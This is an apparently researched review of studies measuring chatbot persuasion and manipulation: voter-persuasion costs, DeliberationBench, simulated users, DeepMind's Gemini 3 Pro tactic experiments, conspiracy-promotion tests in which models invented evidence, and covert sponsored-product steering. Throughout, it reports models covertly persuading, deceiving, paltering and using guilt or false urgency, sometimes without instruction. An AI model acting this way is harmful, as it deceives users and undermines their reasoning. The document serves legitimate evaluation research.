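| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
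|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the range for chatbots in the journal version as $48 to $75.

Chatbots appear to have an advantage because the researchers discounted the video's effect but not the chatbot's. They assumed that the video would have only 1 per cent of its measured effect outside an experiment, when nobody has to pay attention. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they consulted. The median estimate was 14 per cent, which would lower the video's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures.

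Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. The people they recruited on Prolific engaged with it more willingly than those recruited through Meta. Hedrih adds that participants may consider a chatbot more neutral when they know it is part of a scientific study. The "persuaded voters" changed their opinion about college fees, which does not necessarily change how they vote.

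Newer models could lower the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign advertisement on support for the same immigration policy. If an advantage of that size lasted, the cost would fall by about a third. But better arguments would do little to recruit people. Of the 8,253 Meta users who saw the offer of $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If the lasting effect were 5 points, those conversations would change about 57,000 opinions.

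### Whether paid experiments overstate the risk

People seldom discuss politics with chatbots, which is the main reason to expect less persuasion in ordinary use than in the experiment. Kalla and his co-authors cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, during the midterm campaign. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own platform, immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent, so a chatbot told to argue covertly about either would have had far fewer openings than it had for basic income. Attitudes on those subjects are also more settled than on basic income. Because participants were paid and given suggested topics, the chatbot's instructions probably produced more persuasion than they would in normal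 use.

A small share of conversations can still involve a larger share of people. If 0.5 per cent of chatbot conversations during a campaign concern the election, someone who has 200 conversations in that time would have one about it on average. Such conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics, but the percentages do not measure how concentrated they are.

Other features of the field experiment may have made covert persuasion look weaker than it could be. The instructions limited the chatbot to a sentence or two, and a determined company could allow more. The company could also train the model to persuade, which made chatbots more effective in the British experiments, or draw on biased sources. Participants had used this chatbot for only four weeks when the persuasion began, whereas people may use a commercial assistant for years. As people rely on assistants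 for more decisions, there should be more chances to persuade them.

The main uncertainty is how easily a chatbot can sway people who ask it for political advice. A voter who asks which candidate to support has raised the subject herself and wants an answer, so the estimates from paid conversations may be closer to the risk she faces than the 0.034 SD estimate from the eight-week covert study. She may also be undecided and easier to move than the average participant, or so interested in politics that she is harder to move. To find out, researchers would have to vary the slant of a chatbot's answers only when users themselves start a conversation about an election, which would mean steering voters in a real election.

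## Deliberative polls as a yardstick for AI influence

A persuasion experiment measures how far a chatbot moves people's opinions, but not whether the change is an improvement. People who disagree about politics will disagree about that too. If a chatbot makes its users more favourable to a wealth tax, supporters of the tax may think the users have become better informed, while opponents may think the users have fallen for propaganda.

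Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx designed *DeliberationBench* to judge a chatbot's influence without settling that dispute. People who cannot agree about a wealth tax might still agree that a fair way to change someone's mind about it is to give her balanced information, let her talk to people who disagree, and let her question experts from both sides. Deliberative polls do this and record how far opinions move, so their results can serve as a standard.

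In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose that an AI system should influence a user's views in much the same way as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. They reject the simpler rule that a chatbot should not influence users' opinions, because a model trained to follow that rule might stop people from changing their minds even when they wanted to.

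The argument assumes that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion. Earlier research gives this some support. Luskin and colleagues found little sign of group pressure in 21 polls, and in New Haven opinions on tax sharing changed only after people had discussed it. But *DeliberationBench* acknowledges that there is no neutral way to choose the arguments for a briefing.

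### Comparing chats with polls

The standard comes from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total.

| Deliberative poll | Participants | Subjects used | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets and energy sources | 12 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Voting rules | 8 |
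| Meta Community Forum on generative AI (2023) | 393 | How chatbots should behave | 36 |

For the chatbot side of the comparison, 4,088 Americans recruited through Prolific rated the proposals on one of twelve topics. They then talked to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed their topic and the rest talked about travel.

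The models were not told to persuade. In the discussion group, their only instruction was to keep their name and maker secret, so that people's feelings about a company would not affect the result. Each participant started from an editable message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. The experiment is therefore closer to ordinary use than the persuasion studies are, although participants were still paid to take part.

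The researchers compared the average change in support for each proposal in the chats with the average change in the polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the chats too, both for the 29 proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for the 36 on chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers detected no association for either set among people who had chatted about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

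The travel group's results make it unlikely that the match arose just from answering twice or talking to a machine. But the contrast is less decisive than the p-values suggest, because the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group. Its averages were therefore noisier, and a weak association would have been harder to detect. A more direct test would subtract the travel group's change on each proposal from the discussion group's and compare the difference with the polls.

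Random error also makes the association look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of chat shifts × reliability of poll shifts)

If half the variance in each set of shifts is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. A low correlation could therefore mean that a chatbot influences people differently from a deliberative poll, or that the study had too few participants.

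### Similar models, different effects on polarisation

The six models appeared to influence people in similar ways. Tests found a difference between models on only one of the twelve topics, emission targets (p = 0.01), and it was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Participants' ratings of the conversations differed much more between models, so here again people's opinion of a persuader was a poor guide to its effect. They found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities.

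The evidence that the models are alike is weaker than it looks, because only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 0 to 10 scale, two models would have to differ by about 0.9 points on a proposal for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Chatbots that haven't been told to persuade will rarely differ by that much. A developer who wants to know whether a new model influences people differently from the last one would need far more participants, or fewer topics.

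The chatbot conversations differed most clearly from the polls in their effect on polarisation. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). After the chatbot conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which was not a significant change (p = 0.71). The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 in the chatbot conversations, although this rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07).

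Comparing average shifts can miss this difference. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal 8 and Republicans rate it 4. A deliberative poll might bring them to 7 and 5, while a chatbot leaves them at 8 and 4. With equal numbers in each party, the overall average stays at 6 in both cases, so the comparison would show no difference between the chatbot and the poll.

The designers suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, may explain why the parties didn't converge, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that a chatbot user never meets anyone from the other party. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* showed that chatbots can reduce polarisation when instructed to disagree, so the result probably reflects the models' default behaviour. Researchers could check by telling half the chatbots to raise the best arguments against whatever the user says.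 If the gap between the parties narrowed only among those chatbots' users, a lack of disagreement would be the likely cause.

### What a good score leaves open

A correlation measures only whether the two sets of shifts follow the same pattern. Suppose a poll moves opinion by −1, 0 and +1 points on three proposals and a chatbot moves it by +1, +2 and +3. The correlation is 1, even though the chatbot and the poll moved opinion in opposite directions on the first proposal. A chatbot that moved opinion ten times as far as the poll did on every proposal could also score 1. Evaluators should report the direction and size of the shifts alongside the correlation.

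A chatbot and a deliberative poll can also produce the same shift in opinion for different reasons. For example, a chatbot might raise support for nuclear power by the same amount whether it explained how modern reactors limit waste or invented a statistic. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests, such as whether people end up with more accurate beliefs and whether the model represents different views fairly.

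A chatbot could also lose marks for doing better than a deliberative poll. For example, it might tell users about a study published after the poll and move them in the opposite direction from the poll's participants. The designers respond by investigating large differences one by one and worrying most about those that benefit the company that made the model. The benchmark suits this purpose because more than half its proposals concern rules for chatbots. One is about whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise conversations, which some developers have a commercial interest in.

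Polls also go out of date. The designers left out immigration, among other subjects, because the relevant facts had changed since the 2019 poll, even though opinions on it had moved a great deal in Dallas and the parties had converged. The designers expect many of the proposals they used to need new polls soon, and say this would require steady funding for the organisations that run them.

Even a recent poll is only one sample of people in one set of discussions. The designers have to assume that a different random sample would have moved in roughly the same way. They could test this by randomly dividing a poll's small groups into two halves and comparing the average shifts. If the two shifts match only moderately, nobody should expect a chatbot's results to match either one closely. This test would not detect an influence on both halves, such as a slanted briefing.

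The benchmark also depends on when participants are surveyed. Most of the change in Dallas later faded, so the follow-up answers would set a different standard from the immediate ones. A chatbot that matches the immediate answers may not leave its users with the opinions that poll participants eventually hold.

The participants also differed, since the America in One Room polls used random samples of the public, while the chatbot users came from Prolific. All of them were American. The designers note that deliberative polling's idea of legitimate influence comes from Western liberal democracy. People in other traditions might prefer a different standard.

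For these reasons the designers warn developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark. Such training could produce a model that pushes users towards the published poll results by whatever method works, including deception. The model would score very well but defeat the purpose of the standard. Kroner Dale and colleagues regard a correlation of zero, and especially a negative one, as a cause for concern, but they do not treat a correlation of 1 as the ideal. On that reading, the positive association in the first experiment is mildly reassuring about the six models, though it doesn't show that they influence people as well as a deliberative poll does.

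### Can simulated people replace the human audience?

Recruiting thousands of people for every new model is expensive. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to have AI models play the users, and to run an experiment with people only when the simulation produces an unusual result. They intend to check the simulated users against experimental data first. Several teams have already tested how well models imitate people changing their minds.

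In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) described 526 participants in the 2019 America in One Room poll to a model, using 13 characteristics such as party, age, education and income. The model answered the survey as each person, then answered again after receiving the balanced briefing, without seeing its earlier answers. The table shows changes in agreement with five statements about people on the other political side, such as "They are not thinking clearly", on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 10 (agree).

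| Who answered | Average change | Wali and Tayyab's description |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 | Less hostile |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Almost no movement |

The last three models simulated only 100 people each. None of the five models reproduced the human pattern, and an evaluator who relied on GPT-5.1 would have concluded that balanced information makes partisans more hostile.

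The size of the overshoot is less certain. Wali and Tayyab put it at five to seven times the human change, but one of the five statements is favourable, saying that people on the other side "have good reasons". Human agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, and the average in the table counts that rise as hostility. Reversing the score for that statement makes the average human change −0.62 and Gemini's −1.31, about twice as large. GPT-5.1 still moved the wrong way, by +0.53.

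When the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated answers of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points on the original average. Much of Gemini's movement seems to come from having any text in front of the question. If the irrelevant articles are the control, the political briefing itself changed Gemini's answers by −0.61 points and GPT-5.1's by +1.25. Treating the raw change in simulated answers as the effect of the information would have been badly wrong for both models.

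Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the comparison is also uneven, because the people in Dallas had a whole weekend of discussion while the models received only the briefing. In New Haven, briefing papers alone had no apparent effect, so DeepSeek's lack of movement could be close to how people would respond if they only read the briefing. DeepSeek still imitated individuals poorly, because 97 per cent of its answers on these statements moved by less than a point, compared with about a quarter of the human answers.

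### Simulated discussions

Letting the models talk to each other does not solve the problem. In *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a 2026 benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, groups of five AI agents discussed twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. The 1,980 runs covered eleven combinations of models and settings, and a third were controls in which the agents answered the survey twice without a discussion. The models' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of how respectful and well justified they were, almost the same as the 2.98 for human participants in a European deliberative poll.

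The agents' opinions followed a different pattern. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reports the average distance between two members' sets of survey answers before and after discussion.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assemblies | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| AI agents, brief instructions | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |
| AI agents, detailed instructions on deliberation | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |

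The people moved closer together, while the agents moved slightly apart. The more important result is that the agents began with only about a third as much variety as the people, so they had little disagreement to resolve. Discussion may not account for all of the human convergence of 1.21, because Goyal and colleagues found that people's answers become more alike when they simply answer the same questions twice.

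Flechtner also gave each agent a set of values drawn from real assembly members' answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, above the human level. Discussion then brought the agents closer on the considerations behind an issue but not on which policies they preferred, whereas in human assemblies agreement on policies grew more. This was a small pilot with two models and three topics, but it suggests that varied starting opinions are not enough to produce human-like change.

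Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of first-survey respondents and tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57 to 59 per cent. Initial support in the simulated publics ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model, and all six finished with a majority against.

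The researchers then ran the discussions again with each agent able to see only its own contributions. The final result was within 9 points of the result from the original discussions, which means much of the movement did not depend on hearing other agents. A transcript in which agents respond to each other and then change position is therefore not evidence that the responses caused the change. Every model could correctly report which side the real public had taken, so ignorance of the outcome does not explain the problem either.

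### When simulation is good enough

A simulation of chatbot users only has to predict how one person responds to arguments, which may be easier than reproducing a group discussion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 British people read Reddit comments on three subjects, including universal basic income, and then simulated each person with six models. Five of the six models showed no systematic error in one direction when given the person's real starting opinion, but all six failed when they had to generate that opinion from the person's age, personality and other traits.

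This suggests a compromise in which researchers could ask real people for their opinions and simulate only what happens next. Some errors would remain. In the same study, the simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts. The models also could not predict which comments people would find convincing, which an evaluator needs to know when comparing two chatbots.

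Other results are more favourable to simulation. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play participants in experiments on foreign-policy decisions, some of them made in groups. The simulated effect was in the same direction as the human one in five of six group comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11 per cent of the time, so the group result alone is modest evidence, although the simulation was also right in all three experiments with individuals.

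A much larger test used 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the real effects across 156 comparisons, so it was good at telling large effects from small ones. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examines how much of this success required any response to the treatments. The paper counts a prediction as matching if it was reliably within 0.20 SD of the human effect. GPT-4 matched on 58 comparisons, but on 42 of those a prediction of no effect would also have matched.

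A prediction of zero passes this test whenever

size of the human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < 0.20.

An effect of 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.06 gives 0.15, so a simulator that did not respond to the treatment would pass. The other 16 matches are evidence for GPT-4, because an equally noisy but unresponsive simulator would produce fewer than two on average. But the difference between two ordinary chatbots may often be too small for this test to distinguish a good simulator from a useless one.

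Simulations with newer models can also understate how much people respond. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments that told people how widely others shared their concern about climate change. Beliefs about what others thought and did moved by 0.351 SD among real participants, compared with 0.065 SD in the simulations.

An LLM can simulate people's answers realistically and still wrongly estimate how a treatment changes them. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared simulated responses with those of 59,508 people in 62 countries. The similarity between simulated and human answers was only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimated treatment effects, and choosing the model or prompt with the most lifelike answers could make those estimates worse.

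The plan to run human experiments only when a simulation flags a problem is therefore risky. If simulated users barely respond to a tactic that works on real ones, the model will pass the simulation and nobody will run the experiment that would expose the mistake. Developers could guard against this by also running human experiments on a random sample of the models that pass. The proportion of those experiments that found a problem would show how often the simulation was missing one.

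## Measuring manipulation as distinct from persuasion

*DeliberationBench* judges a chatbot by where its users' opinions end up. Whether the chatbot manipulated those users also depends on how it changed their minds, and writers on manipulation distinguish it from persuasion in at least four ways.

Some researchers define manipulation by tactic. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind listed manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. A list is convenient because an evaluator can search a transcript for each technique. But DeepMind counts an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, since a doctor who describes the risks of smoking also causes fear. To apply that rule, the evaluator has to know how serious the danger is.

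Others, including Simon, distinguish manipulation from persuasion by deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something false. This definition covers lies and misleading selections of true facts, but not wearing someone down with guilt without saying anything untrue.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Both a liar and a persuader who relies on guilt can meet this definition. It is difficult to apply because a transcript gives only indirect evidence of what happens in the person's mind.

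The fourth approach is to look at harm. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues think harm alone is a poor guide for testing a model before release, because researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on participants and because many small harms may add up to a large one across a society. They also think manipulation wrongs people even when it fails.

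These definitions can disagree about a single conversation. Imagine a woman choosing between two sleeping tablets. One works within 20 minutes but leaves 30 per cent of users groggy the next morning, and the other is slow but has few side effects. Her preference for the fast tablet starts at 50 out of 100, and a chatbot moves it to 60. It might have done so in any of these ways:

- It described the speed and the grogginess accurately.
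- It described the speed accurately and hid the grogginess.
- It described both accurately, then told her that her tiredness was making her a bad mother.

The accurate chatbot informed her. The one that hid the grogginess deceived her, although it said nothing false and used none of the tactics on DeepMind's list. The one that called her a bad mother used guilt. Whether she was harmed may depend on whether she has to drive at eight the next morning. A randomised experiment would measure the same 10-point effect for all three chatbots, because the ratings it compares are identical.

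### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both the tactics and their results. They ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

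- **Tactics:** the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Goal only:** the model had a hidden goal and no instruction to use those tactics. Its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** participants used no AI and turned over cards with short written arguments.

The cards also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures how much more a conversation achieved than a few written arguments did, and understates the total effect of hearing the case.

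In the policy experiments, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two dietary supplements. Afterwards they could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition, staking bonus money on their investment strategy or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

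A view "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards favoured. It "strengthened" if the person started out neutral or on that side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
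| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Finance: choice flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 327 people flipped under the tactics condition and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.4, but the share of people who flipped was less than twice as high under the tactics condition (65 per cent) as with the cards (35 per cent).

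The researchers conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The finance result is clear, but the AI's advantage in health looks small because the cards worked so well there. Under the tactics condition, more people flipped on health (55 per cent) than on policy (49 per cent). The researchers suggest that people may have found the health cards convincing because they took the form of reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of built-in safety rules on medical subjects.

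Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or spend money, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. But these comparisons combined people who had chatted with the AI and people who had read the cards. People in India may have been more willing to sign a petition whether the case for it came from the AI or the cards. To show that the AI was more manipulative in one country than another, the researchers would have to compare how much more effective it was than the cards in each country.

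### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of manipulative tactics "propensity":

propensity = responses containing at least one tactic ÷ all responses

The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming or maligning another group, making people doubt the information around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. "Efficacy" is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking to the AI than after reading the cards.

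Another AI model checked the policy conversations for manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses under the tactics condition and in 8.8 per cent under the goal-only condition. The model being tested therefore produced some manipulation when it was given a goal but no instructions to manipulate.

Using tactics more than three times as often made little difference to the results. On policy, 49 per cent of people flipped in the tactics condition and 46 per cent in the goal-only condition. The margin of error on that difference is about six points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but not one proportional to the increase in the use of tactics.

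One likely reason is that the model gave ordinary arguments in both conditions, and these produced most of the persuasion. Another is that some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

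The evidence that propensity does not predict efficacy comes only from the policy experiments, because the researchers had not checked their automated judge on the other subjects. In health, people were 14 points more likely to flip under the tactics condition than under the goal-only condition, but nobody counted the tactics in those conversations. The tactics might not have caused the gap, since only the goal-only model was told not to deceive.

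The counts are also uncertain. The automated judge labelled 95 per cent of clear examples correctly but agreed with human labels on only 57 per cent of a harder set. On a small sample of hard cases, agreement between the judge and experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between experts and laypeople was slightly below 0. If people can't agree on what counts as maligning a group, errors in the counts will make any real link between tactics and changed minds look weaker than it is.

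Propensity also depends on who is talking to the model. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the rates rose to 64.5 and 22.3 per cent. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have greatly overestimated how often the model manipulated these participants.

### Adding a standard of truth

In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so a rise in belief was nearly always a move away from the truth. In most policy studies, the direction of a change does not show whether people moved toward or away from the truth.

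For the first experiment, the researchers removed almost all safeguards from GPT-4o. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. With the standard version, which kept OpenAI's safeguards, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. These are raw changes, but earlier studies of the same kind found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

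Participants' ratings would not have revealed which chatbot was misleading. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the truthful one's, and the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more after they talked to the misleading chatbot. The comparison slightly favours that chatbot, because participants had picked theories they found partly believable and may have enjoyed hearing support for them.

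The researchers then told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory dropped to 5.9 per cent, from 22.8 per cent in the previous experiment. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't try to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory once it started presenting accurate facts.

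Fact-checking individual claims is not enough to detect manipulation. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 points in the third. A chatbot can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a tactic Costello and colleagues call "paltering". An evaluator therefore has to fact-check the conclusion as well as each claim.

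In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini but raised belief by more, although the margins of error overlap. As in DeepMind's study, the frequency of bad behaviour was a poor predictor of its effect. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. This is reassuring about the released model but doesn't show how persuasive it would be without its safeguards.

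Checking whether a claim is true does not always show whether someone was manipulated either. An adviser can pass on a false claim they sincerely believe without manipulating anyone, and a manipulator can frighten someone into believing something true.

### Promotion that shoppers did not notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by whether people knew what was happening to them. Its 2,012 participants, all frequent readers of e-books, each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better than the others on average. People choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

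Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no steering scored zero.

| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*: condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
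|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, but told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The scores are low mainly because few people suspected anything. Only 22 per cent of those who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any steering, and only 15 per cent did when it hid its intent. Those who noticed usually named the right books. Hiding the intent also made the chatbot less persuasive, so a seller would have to choose between persuading more customers and avoiding suspicion.

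The unlabelled promotion was manipulative under a definition based on deception or hidden aims. The evidence that it harmed participants is weaker. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had steered were about as likely to keep theirs as everyone else. In the three conditions with active promotion, between 30 and 39 per cent kept their book at first. That share fell by about five percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, so most of those who had kept their book still did. A free e-book matters little, though, and people might feel differently about a loan or a medicine.

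### What the law asks of developers

The prohibition in Article 5 of the AI Act combines several of these definitions. It covers techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and it includes a test of significant harm. A company that covertly steered people towards free e-books would probably cause too little harm to violate it. The Act doesn't specify how much harm or opinion change triggers the prohibition.

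According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), providers that sign the code of practice agree to decide whether each systemic risk it lists is acceptable, and to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on that judgment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. The code does not require a particular score on a persuasion test.

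### How the developers treat it

Google has come closest to a formal threshold. Version 3.1 of its safety framework, from April 2026, keeps the exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation introduced in September 2025. A model should first reach an "alert threshold", which prompts a closer assessment and a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case before external release, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

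King describes the nine experiments as the foundation of Google's manipulation tests for its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. But the threshold refers to severe harm, while the experiments involved invented supplements and small bonuses, so someone at Google has to judge how the experimental results relate to the threshold. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

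The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "critical" threshold for persuasion, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 on the grounds that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and argued that the developer isn't excused from responding just because society also needs to respond.

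OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its obligations under the European code, describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess that risk. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but those thresholds are hard to apply to an influence campaign that slightly shifts the views of millions of people.

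The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no threshold for persuasion of the public. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Manipulation comes up under misaligned AI, where evidence that a model lacks the propensity to deceive or manipulate its users can support the case that it is safe. Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

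*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the February edition of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, presents tests of ten newly released models that measure how far one AI model shifts another's opinion. The laboratory found newer reasoning models more persuasive than earlier ones. It also developed a training method to make models harder to persuade, which cut opinion-shift scores by up to 62 per cent without weakening the models' general abilities. The method is relevant when AI agents deal with one another, but it does not directly protect people from manipulative chatbots.

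### Why nobody has set a number

Google's and OpenAI's frameworks and Anthropic's scaling policy contain no numerical threshold for persuasion or manipulation. DeepMind's results show how difficult it would be to choose one. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with an odds ratio above 2 for flipped beliefs, Gemini 3 Pro under the tactics condition would exceed the limit in finance (3.4) and, narrowly, in policy (2.1), but not in health (1.4). If the health cards had persuaded only as many people as the finance cards did, the health ratio would have been about 2.3, which is over the limit, even though the model had changed the same number of minds.
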